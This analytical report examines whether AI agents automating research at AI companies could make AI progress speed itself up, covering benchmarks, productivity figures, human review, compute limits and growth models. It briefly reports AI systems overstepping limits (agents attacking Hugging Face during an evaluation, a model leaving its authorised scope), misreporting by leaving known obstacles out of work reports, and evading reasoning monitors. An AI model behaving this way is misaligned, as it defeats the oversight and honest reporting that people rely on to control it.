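Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. From the companies' own data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark tasks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks predict.

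Part of the gap comes from how METR measures the length of a task. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this, but accounting for it would still leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

An 80% standard is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with the length of a task. Suppose an agent's success rate on a task of length t is

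1 / (1 + t/h),

where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. This is a simple version of the curves that METR fits to its results. If h is four hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. Now suppose that another 15% of all tasks fail because the request was unclear or a tool was broken. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest, which it does only when they take 15 minutes. The length for 50% success falls much less, from 4 hours to 2.8. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, but the result depends a good deal on how common they are.

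OpenAI's results on longer tasks look less like a slowdown. If the same curve holds and each group's typical task is in the middle of its range, the October success rates put h at roughly three hours. The rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies that h doubled about every 4.6 months, and the rise from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks implies every 3.8 months, both close to the pace on benchmarks. These doubling times also assume that researchers delegated similar tasks in March and October, which OpenAI doubts. Naam's case is therefore stronger on agents' current reliability than on their rate of improvement.

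### Trials with other developers

Independent experiments show why researchers' impressions of their own speed need checking. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

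The models in that trial are long out of date, so it is poor evidence of how agents affect developers in late 2026. It is better evidence of how unreliable self-reports can be, because even after finishing the work, the developers were wrong about whether AI had helped.

METR began a second trial with developers in August 2025. Its *February 2026 progress report* includes the new data as part of METR's work on measuring how much AI research is accelerating. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

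METR thinks these results probably understate the gain. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks where AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. As agents improve, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them for comparison, and an AI company that ran the same trial on its own researchers would have the same problem.

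Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that gains also shrink between writing code and releasing it. In their study of software output, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. These results may not fully apply to AI companies, which build models and can use better tools internally without releasing them. Still, they are a reason to expect an eightfold rise in merged code to bring a much smaller rise in finished research.

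### Why the figures cannot be combined

The companies' multiples look alike, but they count different things and start from different baselines.

| Multiple | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | Working without AI |
| 8 | Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | Working without AI |
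| 1.9 | Yearly gain in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.17 | Yearly gain in OpenAI's version of the ECI since August 2025 | Epoch's estimate since late 2024 |

Multiplying the fourfold and eightfold figures to get a 32-fold gain counts the same gain twice, because an engineer who reports producing four times as much has already included the extra code. Combining a multiple with a share can be just as misleading. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. But that 20% includes code that other software generated automatically and some of Claude's work that Anthropic failed to trace, so it doesn't show that people now write more code by hand than they did before they had agents.

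Even a perfectly measured speedup depends on the baseline. AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers between March 2024 and October 2025. If it made them 1.2 times as fast then, and the pace has since risen 1.7-fold because of AI, research now moves about twice as fast as it would without AI. The 1.7-fold rise is the relevant figure for judging whether the feedback loop is getting stronger, and the twofold total is the one for estimating how much research would slow if the agents were switched off.

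## Which work do people still do?

Staff at the AI companies write much less of their own code than they did in 2024. They still choose research directions, review what agents produce, help agents that get stuck, and decide what the company may train or release. Better models could take over much of the first three tasks, though nobody knows how soon. Companies could already let software decide what to train or release, but they leave those decisions to people for safety.

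### Choosing directions

OpenAI's staff say that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, which covers the company's November report. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas and said models had helped carry them out. In pre-training, however, some researchers had worked out solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

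People aren't very good at remembering where their ideas came from. If a researcher reads an agent's summary of 50 experiments and then thinks of a new one, the idea will probably feel like the researcher's own. The answers are also somewhat out of date, since much of the thinking behind a model released in September probably happened months earlier, when agents were weaker.

Sarma and colleagues note that no AI company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, or how much compute AI-directed experiments use. Their finding that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda therefore covers only what companies have chosen to reveal. CSET suggests asking what fraction of improvements would merit naming an AI system as first author, and comparing the compute used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments. The compute figure would be especially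 informative, because chips are scarce and a company is unlikely to use many of them to test ideas it doesn't trust.

OpenAI's usage records are consistent with its staff's accounts. The company sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings, and little of the work was high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that agents did more work in every phase than in January, including deciding priorities.

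OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at judging which ideas are worth testing. One pre-training researcher agreed but was not at all confident that this would last.

Anthropic has tried to measure this skill, which people in the field call research judgement or research taste. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

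Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The figure of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If w is the share of a researcher's decisions that are weak, and the two figures apply to the same model, Claude would have the better proposal in a fraction

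0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all decisions. If a quarter of decisions are weak, that comes to 31%. Claude would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. Even at 31%, Claude could be a valuable second opinion for a researcher who suspects that a project has gone off course, but a researcher who always followed its advice would do worse.

The judge is another weak point. A Claude model may prefer proposals that sound like its own, although the 20% result on strong choices shows that it doesn't always. It also judges with hindsight, so it may mark down a sensible step that turned out badly. Most importantly, the test begins after somebody has chosen the problem, and deciding how to investigate a low score is easier than deciding whether the benchmark matters.

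Anthropic gives two reasons to think that human judgement won't hold back progress for long. One is that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The other is that models have already acquired skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and judgement may be another. Anthropic also accepts that more compute and data might not give models the judgement of a great researcher, in which case further progress would require a new idea.

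Training AI to choose research directions is harder than training it to explain jokes, because the results of a choice may take months to appear and nobody sees what the rejected options would have produced. Small decisions within a project give much quicker feedback, and companies now record thousands of them. AI can therefore be good at some kinds of judgement and poor at others.

Even if people keep the job of setting research directions, they can direct far more research. If setting directions took up 5% of the labour and agents did the rest without taking up human time, Amdahl's law implies that the same staff could direct 20 times as much work. Choosing well would also matter more, since Anthropic's staff already have many more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

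### Reviewing

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code and everyone now produces eight times as much, reviewing all of it carefully would take the whole working day. The company can then let code wait, review it less carefully or have AI review part of it.

Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it can't replace it because it would have missed the other two thirds. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

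In the example above, an AI reviewer reliable enough for people to skip 90% of changes would cut the engineer's eight hours to 48 minutes. The hard part is knowing which changes to skip. For much ordinary code, automatic tests and a second model may be enough to identify them, and a company can undo a mistake once it notices one. An error in the code that measures a new model's safety is more dangerous because it may cause no visible failure.

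Reviewing an agent's work also takes more than reading its report. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Suppose an agent reports a 2% gain but doesn't mention that three of its ten runs crashed. A manager who reads only the report may approve a change that makes training less stable. To catch this, someone has to look at the runs, which takes much longer than reading the report.

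Human review may shrink before AI can properly replace it. Participants in CSET's workshop expected automated research to produce fewer results in a form people can understand, and to leave less time for checking them. If a company cuts review because it is in a hurry, the loop will speed up, but the extra speed is not evidence that AI has learned to review.

### Rescuing agents and supplying unwritten knowledge

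OpenAI's agents often need some human help even with tasks they complete. As tasks get longer and more complex, the agents depend more on people to check their work, clarify instructions and redirect them, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026).

This limits how many agents one person can use. Suppose an agent runs for two hours, then needs 15 minutes of help before it can continue. One person can keep at most nine agents busy. If the agents become ten times as fast but make just as many mistakes, each needs help after 12 minutes, and the same person can't keep even two busy. Faster agents therefore need to become more reliable too, or they will spend most of their time waiting for help.

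By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. A researcher with 16 agents can give each an average of 30 minutes in an eight-hour day. This suggests many agents now need little help, or researchers give up on the ones that get stuck.

Agents often get stuck because they lack information that experienced colleagues know from memory. Over months at work, a researcher may learn that one dataset contains duplicates, or that a certain cluster fails when it is full. According to CSET, an AI model can use only what was in its training data or what someone gives it for the task, and it doesn't accumulate skills from one task to the next. Since CSET's workshop in July 2025, developers have given agents better ways to store and search notes, but notes help only if a person or agent has recorded the right information.

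Much of this knowledge can be written down. Teams at Anthropic keep files that explain their code to Claude, and new employees can ask Claude about systems they have never seen. OpenAI's agents already handle some of the troubleshooting that researchers once took to colleagues. When an agent solves such a problem, the record of its work can help the next agent, unlike a conversation that only the people present heard. The shortage of written knowledge therefore seems temporary, at least for recurring problems.

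Unfamiliar problems are harder, and people may get worse at solving them as they hand over more work. One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, but the risk is plausible because people learn how a system fails partly by building and repairing it. A company could reach a point where its agents need human help only once a month and none of its staff remember how to provide it.

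### Authorising

People also decide whether a training run may start and whether a model is safe enough to release, which sometimes means stopping everything else.

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened its security, testing and monitoring, Help Net Security reports. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered deployment-focused training of the latest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

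OpenAI stopped again in September after a further incident. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The announcement also covered evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

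In November, OpenAI released a new frontier model, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Customers use this model for long tasks that involve tools, so at least part of the September pause must have ended by then. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra did not stop progress for long, since its successor was in the news about seven weeks later.

Some restrictions on agents remain in place while they work. Irtafax reports that OpenAI isolates its riskiest workloads from the internet and keeps testing the barriers around them. Monitoring can use about 20% as much inference compute as the work it checks. At that rate, a company with 120 chips could run agents on 100 and would need the other 20, about a sixth of its capacity, for monitoring.

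A company chooses some of the limits on its loop and can't avoid others. OpenAI could have saved two weeks in August by continuing to train during the incident, but it would have been relying on controls that had just failed. Skipping a pause like this becomes more tempting as the loop speeds up, because two weeks adds about 5% to a ten-month loop but about 23% to a two-month one.

OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), discusses how fast the company should approach it. Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* quotes him as saying that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems. He calls for voluntary slowdowns and for safety standards that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could eventually enforce. He also wants automated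 research to keep people involved in improving AI, which would make human participation a goal in itself and not just a way to make up for abilities that AI lacks.

Competition works against such limits. CSET expects it to push companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if the companies consider the effects undesirable. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company can pause alone, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead. A joint pause would need rules about what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, as well as a way to detect hidden training runs.

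Human authorisation also protects people only if whoever gives it has good evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. If evidence from such monitors becomes less reliable, the person who approves a release may have the authority to stop it but be unable to tell when they should.

### Does human work run out?

CSET's workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The two camps there often failed to address each other's arguments. CSET's report, published in January 2026, describes four ways automation might proceed.

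| Picture | Human work | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Falls towards zero | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | Shrinks as AI does more | Levels off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Remains in tasks that AI can't do | Continues at a manageable pace |
| Expanding pie | Moves to new tasks that AI can't yet do | May be very fast |

The table shows that human work and slow progress don't necessarily go together. In the expanding pie, people stay central to research even if it moves very fast. In the fizzle, AI takes over more and more of the work, but improvements become so hard to find that progress stops accelerating.

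People who expect AI to take over each remaining task see its current weaknesses as temporary. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement. Models have since become much better at using computers, which supports the optimists on this point.

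People who expect human work to persist reply that the tasks AI has taken over are unlike those that remain. Automated tasks tend to be easy to separate from other work, describe and assess. CSET calls the remaining tasks "messy" because their instructions are vague, they depend on a lot of context or on other people, and success is hard to measure. If this difference determines what AI can automate, rapid progress on tidy tasks only means that the companies reach the messy ones sooner. Naam similarly argues that benchmarks favour well-defined problems over the messiness of real work.

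The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. Agents can now do much more than well-defined coding exercises, and Claude has become better at proposing the next research step. People have also found new work to do. OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. It attributes the increase to new hires and to researchers who moved into the field, with faster growth after the July incident. The increase shows where the company wanted more human effort, but it doesn't show that agents couldn't do the work.

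CSET proposes tracking how quickly AI progresses from lower to higher research skills: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. When the workshop's organisers wrote their report, they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress on the highest skills until shortly before full automation. A company where people have made all the important decisions for years could therefore have little warning before that changes.

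## Does the supply of computing power limit the loop?

Even if agents took over all the research work people still do, they would need chips to test their ideas. If extra thinking can replace experiments, the loop can speed up even with a fixed number of chips. If it can't, most of the extra agents will wait for chips.

### What AI companies use their chips for

AI companies use only a small part of their research compute to train the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two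 much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports about documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports put research compute at $1 billion after spreading its cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI, which published the estimate, assumed two. Assuming three would lower the share of final runs to about 8%, so the choice makes little difference. A bigger problem is that these are shares of spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while staff debug a failed job or prepare the next one, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

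OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the accounts that at least 66% of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Neither source separates experiments from final training runs.

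The number of experiments a company can run depends heavily on the size of each one. A company with 800,000 research chips could run about 290,000 experiments a day if each took 66 chip-hours, which is more than its staff could look at. But if its next model needs 200,000 chips for 100 days, a test at 1% of that size takes 200,000 chip-days, so the company can run only four a day. A full-size test would occupy every research chip for 25 days. The debate about compute is largely about these near-frontier experiments, which are close enough in size to the largest models to be a reliable guide to them.

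Agents use the same supply of computing power as the experiments they run. At Anthropic, which runs its compute as one pool for all its work, they also compete with customers, who the company says want more than it can provide. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company will eventually use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers, but 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. If that is right, running the agents will displace few experiments, but the agents will create a huge demand for more of them.

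### How far can labour replace experiments?

Economists use a production function to describe how well one input can replace another. Here it is

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of progress, L is research labour (from people and agents), K is experiment compute and a is the weight of labour. Today's values of Y, L and K all count as 1. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually becomes almost useless without more chips.

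If a and σ are both 0.5, labour grows 100-fold and compute stays fixed, then ρ is −1 and the pace of progress is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2.0. Unlimited labour would remove the first term in the brackets, but the pace would still be only 1/0.5, or 2. Other values of σ give very different results.

| σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
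| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

A company that reached the limit would keep making progress, but adding more agents would not speed it up. Its progress would slow if each improvement took more experiments to find than the last.

The table holds experiment compute fixed, but a company can also move chips from agents to experiments. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the research chips are split evenly between the two. If the agents become 100 times as efficient and the company changes nothing else, progress is 2.0 times as fast. If it also cuts the agents' share to 9% of the research chips and uses the rest for experiments, progress is 3.3 times as fast. The limit on the speedup rises from 2 to 4, because experiments can now have up to twice as many chips. When labour and compute are complements, more efficient agents therefore help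 partly by freeing chips for experiments.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) put it at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit the speedup to 5 times. Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of two, while the loop could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

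Davidson adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise their work around a new mix of inputs. Fast agents might do this in weeks. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He says the choice within this range matters little until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. But at a thousandfold, the formula gives a pace of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0, which is a large difference when predicting the loop's speed.

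Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change the ratio.

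By this measure, compute and labour are strong substitutes, with σ at 2.58. A tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with a roughly 380-fold rise in compute per employee. But Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, rather than its total research compute. These experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper. If a model needs 1,000 times as much compute as an earlier one and compute costs a tenth as much, an experiment of the same relative size costs 100 times as much. With experiments as the measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour does nothing without more experiments.

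If a is 0.5, the same 27 observations therefore imply that 100 times the labour would make progress either about 35 times as fast or no faster at all. Whitfill and Wu show that, in the second case, software progress on fixed compute could grow explosively only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, so it is hard to learn how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Wages, headcounts and model sizes also changed together, so their effects are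 hard to separate.

Later work has not produced a better figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes a σ of 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation, with a range of 0 to 0.83, and explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiment compute limits progress. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their compute to keep their agents, but this shows how much they value their current agents, not how much they would value a hundred times as many with the same chips. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running agents. A company could learn more by giving some teams extra agents and others extra chips, and comparing their progress.

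### Getting more from the same chips

Small experiments can stand in for large ones when results change predictably with size. On a chart with logarithmic scales, a model's error often falls along a nearly straight line as training compute grows. Researchers can train a few small models, draw the line and extend it to the target size. If tests that use a thousandth of the compute are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But mistakes in the prediction grow as the line is extended. A prediction that is off by 2% for each tenfold increase in compute will be off by about 10% after five such increases, which is more than the gain from many real improvements.

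If a company already relies on tests at a thousandth of full size, its current pace already includes the benefit of small tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether compute limits the loop. To change that, agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that they could learn as much from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size, and then from even smaller ones.

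Agents can also reduce the computing time wasted on useless experiments. Suppose 80% of a company's runs turn out to be useless, and an agent monitoring every run can identify these after a tenth of their running time. Stopping them then would cut the average computing time per experiment to 28% of what it was, so the company could test about 3.6 times as many ideas. Raising the share of the chips' theoretical speed that experiments use from 15% to 30% would double that number. A company can't repeat these large gains indefinitely, because it eventually runs out of useless runs to stop and unused chip capacity to fill.

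If more efficient training software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Davidson considers this a serious objection to the argument that compute limits the loop, because that argument assumes the number of experiments stays fixed. But the company will also use the better software to train its next flagship model. If that model is more capable but takes as much compute as the last one, a test at 1% of its size takes as much compute as before, so the software doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run.

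Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he says it didn't. This is good evidence that other things matter too, but it doesn't prove that the experiments matter little, since the number of researchers and total compute both grew enormously over the same period and could have made up for the loss.

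Some improvements need few or no large experiments. The research software Locus, for example, improved a Claude model's results without changing the model. Davidson argues that a shortage of computing power would limit the loop only if it ruled out every route of this kind.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

The strongest evidence against relying on small experiments is that some of the most important advances barely show up in them. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, citing *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). The Transformer brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low.

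An agent that tests designs only at small scale could miss one that is much better at large scale. Suppose a new design needs 5% less compute than the old one in a small test, and the ratio of the old design's compute to the new one's grows by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. At a million times the compute, the old design needs about 12 times as much as the new one. An agent that sees only the small test may dismiss the 5% as noise, or prefer another design that saves 10% at every size. Testing at several sizes would reveal the trend, but the agent would need a reason to use the extra compute on a design that looks mediocre.

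Scale-dependent progress also makes the past a misleading guide to a loop that runs on fixed compute. If some past software gains required growing compute, a company that stopped adding chips could make slower software progress too, however many agents it had. This would also lower the returns to research, which economists use to judge whether a loop can accelerate.

### The months a training run takes

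Even a company with plenty of chips for experiments has to wait for its final training run to finish. Chan and colleagues say such runs can take three months or more, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days. Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes the generation time. He shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capabilities can't rise towards infinity at a particular date, as they do in some simple models of the loop. They could still grow very quickly, because each generation might be a much larger step than the last.

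The company can shorten a training run if it accepts a less capable model. Suppose it cuts a 12-week run to three weeks on the same chips, which leaves a quarter of the training compute. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software halves the compute needed for a given ability about every 4.5 months. At that pace, the shorter run would save nine weeks but set the model back by nine months of software progress. If software progress were ten times as fast, the model would be set back by only about four weeks. A company with a fast loop would therefore have good reason to use shorter runs, unless its best improvements worked only in large ones.

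Further post-training can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Eth and Davidson think workarounds like these could still let the loop accelerate. Chan and colleagues agree that workarounds exist but say it is unclear how much they can help, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

### Can the loop get itself more chips?

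The quickest way for a company to get more research compute is to take it from customers. This would have increased Anthropic's compute for research, training and internal use by at most about half in the first half of 2026, and roughly doubled OpenAI's research compute in 2025. Either company would have lost most of its revenue, and could have done this only once.

A company can also rent more chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a leading developer could grow for some time by outbidding other users. Revenue from better models helps pay for this. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a sudden rise in revenue from one model may not lead to many more chips until several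 models later. Anthropic's five largest existing commitments would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annual revenue at the mid-2026 pace.

AI can also help design better chips. Google's AlphaChip, for instance, arranges the components on a chip. Chip design suits agents well because it is mostly digital work with measurable results, but a finished design still has to be manufactured. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and another 18 months to manufacture, install and connect. If agents cut the design time to three months, the whole process takes 21 months instead of 36, which is 1.7 times as fast. Even if design took no time, the process would be only twice as fast. Chan and colleagues expect software to drive the loop at first because a company can put better software to work almost immediately, while hardware depends on manufacturing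 and construction cycles that last years.

A better chip can spread quickly once it is on sale. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports, citing Epoch AI, that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, half of all AI compute comes from chips less than seven months old. The long delays come earlier, in building factories for chips and the fast memory they need, and in finding enough electricity.

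OpenAI's computing capacity has grown mainly because the company uses more electricity, and less because its chips have become more efficient. According to Epoch AI, capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while power use rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Power use thus grew nine- or tenfold, while computation per watt roughly doubled. If power use kept tripling every year, OpenAI would need about 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027, enough for more than 13 million American homes. Agents can speed up the planning of power stations and data centres, but people and machines still have to build them. Robots might eventually do much of that work and run the chip factories as well, but the robots would have to be built first.

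The loop could still speed up during a shortage of compute. In the production function, doubling the chips doubles the highest pace that unlimited labour can reach. A loop with more agents than it can use would therefore speed up as new data centres opened, unless ideas became harder to find just as quickly. Its acceleration would then depend on how fast the world can build chips and power supplies. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that building much faster would require dramatic changes to the economy.

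## Could the loop keep speeding itself up?

More chips can speed up AI progress for as long as companies keep adding them. With a fixed number of chips, any extra speed has to come from software. Better software makes agents more productive at finding further improvements, but those improvements tend to get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the agents' productivity grows faster than the difficulty.

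### The basic condition

Economists describe this race with a model they first developed for research by people. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems can do on a given number of chips, and let E be research effort. The growth rate of A is

kE^λA^(−β),

where k is a constant. As before, λ shows how much a laboratory gains from adding researchers who work in parallel. The exponent β shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort makes software grow half as fast once the software is four times as efficient.

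While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once agents do all of it, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many agents on the same chips. If E is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ−β).

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles the number of agents, so the next doubling takes less time.

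Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. Progress continues in that case, but the eleventh doubling takes almost three times as long as the first.

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency.

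| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until efficiency grows ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | never | – |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 5 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | about 1.4 | 7% shorter | 4.5 years | 1 billion-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | about 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years | 370-fold |

The last row uses the averages that Chan and colleagues take from studies of three fields of AI. At the end of those 1.5 years, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. In the row above, r is almost the same but the assumed losses from parallel work are heavy, and the same acceleration takes three times as long.

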